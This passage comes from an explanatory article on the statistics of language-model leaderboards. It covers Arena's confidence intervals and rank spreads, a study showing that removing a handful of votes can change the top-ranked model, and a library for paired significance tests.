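The percentage of pairs separated also changes with the choice of models. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports 80% for Arena-Hard, 73.3% for AlpacaEval 2 and 84.4% for its own benchmark. These percentages are consistent with a comparison of ten models (45 pairs), in which the new benchmark would have separated only two more pairs than Arena-Hard. Chatbot Arena separated every pair. The paper suggests that this is because Chatbot Arena has more comparisons and compares each model with many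 opponents instead of one baseline.

### Ranks from human votes

Arena, which used to call itself LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to users' votes. Under its earlier name, LMArena wrote that it had always published confidence intervals beside the scores. Arena now shows two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread uses the intervals to give a best and a worst possible rank:

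best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

An invented example with three models shows how this works.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494 to 1506 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1492 | 1487 to 1497 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
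| C | 1484 | 1479 to 1489 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and C are tied, because both could be second, even though C's interval is entirely below A's. A and B have overlapping intervals, but if their errors are independent, the difference between them has a z-score of 2.0. The rank spread is a reasonable guide to where one model might rank, but not to whether two models differ.

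A model's rank can also fall without any change in its score, because a new model with a higher score pushes it down. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models on October 22, 23 and 24, 2026. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking also changed when the analysts controlled for length and markdown formatting. The interval around a score, whether adjusted for style or not, doesn't account for how the choice to adjust affects the score.

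Leaving out confidence intervals can make ordinary noise look like a fault in a leaderboard. Critics of Arena reported that submitting the same model twice could produce substantially different scores. Arena replied that such scores were within a reasonable confidence interval, and that the critics had omitted the intervals it had given them.

### How few votes can change the top places

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they approximate:

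1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, leaving out ties.
2. Choose a model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the closest scores.
3. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, using a formula for the effect of removing one observation from a logistic regression.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a set limit.
5. Refit the model and check whether the order has changed.

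Removing as little as 0.02% of the data could change the top-ranked model, whether the judges were people or a language model. Searching about 50,000 votes for such a subset takes less than three minutes on a personal computer. MT-Bench's human preferences were more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written prompts.

A statistical tie would produce most of this sensitivity. If two models have 2,000 head-to-head votes, the standard error of the leader's margin is about √2,000, or 45 votes, so the margin must be about 88 votes to reach significance. Erasing that margin would require deleting 88 of the leader's wins. If deleting two is enough, the margin was about 0.04 standard errors. The full ranking is more complicated because votes on other pairs also affect the scores, but a lead that depends on a few votes was probably never separable.

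Huang and colleagues cite separate work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top rankings. Confidence intervals don't account for this kind of manipulation because their calculation assumes that votes are honest.

### Software and surveys of reporting

Authors can use *evalci*, a July 2026 library by Chandrahas, instead of writing their own tests. It reads a table with one row per model and test item. It can load logs from two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, or a plain spreadsheet file. One function call compares two models and returns the difference, a 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items.

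By default, the library runs a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each item. To compute the interval, it resamples these differences. To compute the p-value, it can randomly flip their signs many times and count how often the average is at least as large as the observed one, because each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative if the models were equally good. Other functions handle clustered items, corrections for multiple tests and sample-size calculations. Chandrahas checked the results against an established statistics package or, for small samples, against every possible pattern of signs.

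A team with saved AlpacaEval verdicts could compute a paired interval for the raw win rate from a spreadsheet of those verdicts. An interval for the LC win rate would still require the bootstrap that refits the regression. For human votes, Arena has released a package that fits the Bradley-Terry model and computes intervals for the ratings, with or without controlling for style.

Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey in which Dror and colleagues found that papers in two leading natural language processing venues routinely ignored or misapplied significance testing. Chandrahas also writes that most researchers who publish evaluations have not computed error bars because they would have had to write the tests by hand, but gives no count. The 2018 survey covers natural language processing broadly and predates win rates from GPT-4 judges, so it can't show how many alignment papers report an interval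 today, or how many of those intervals are for the difference between two methods.
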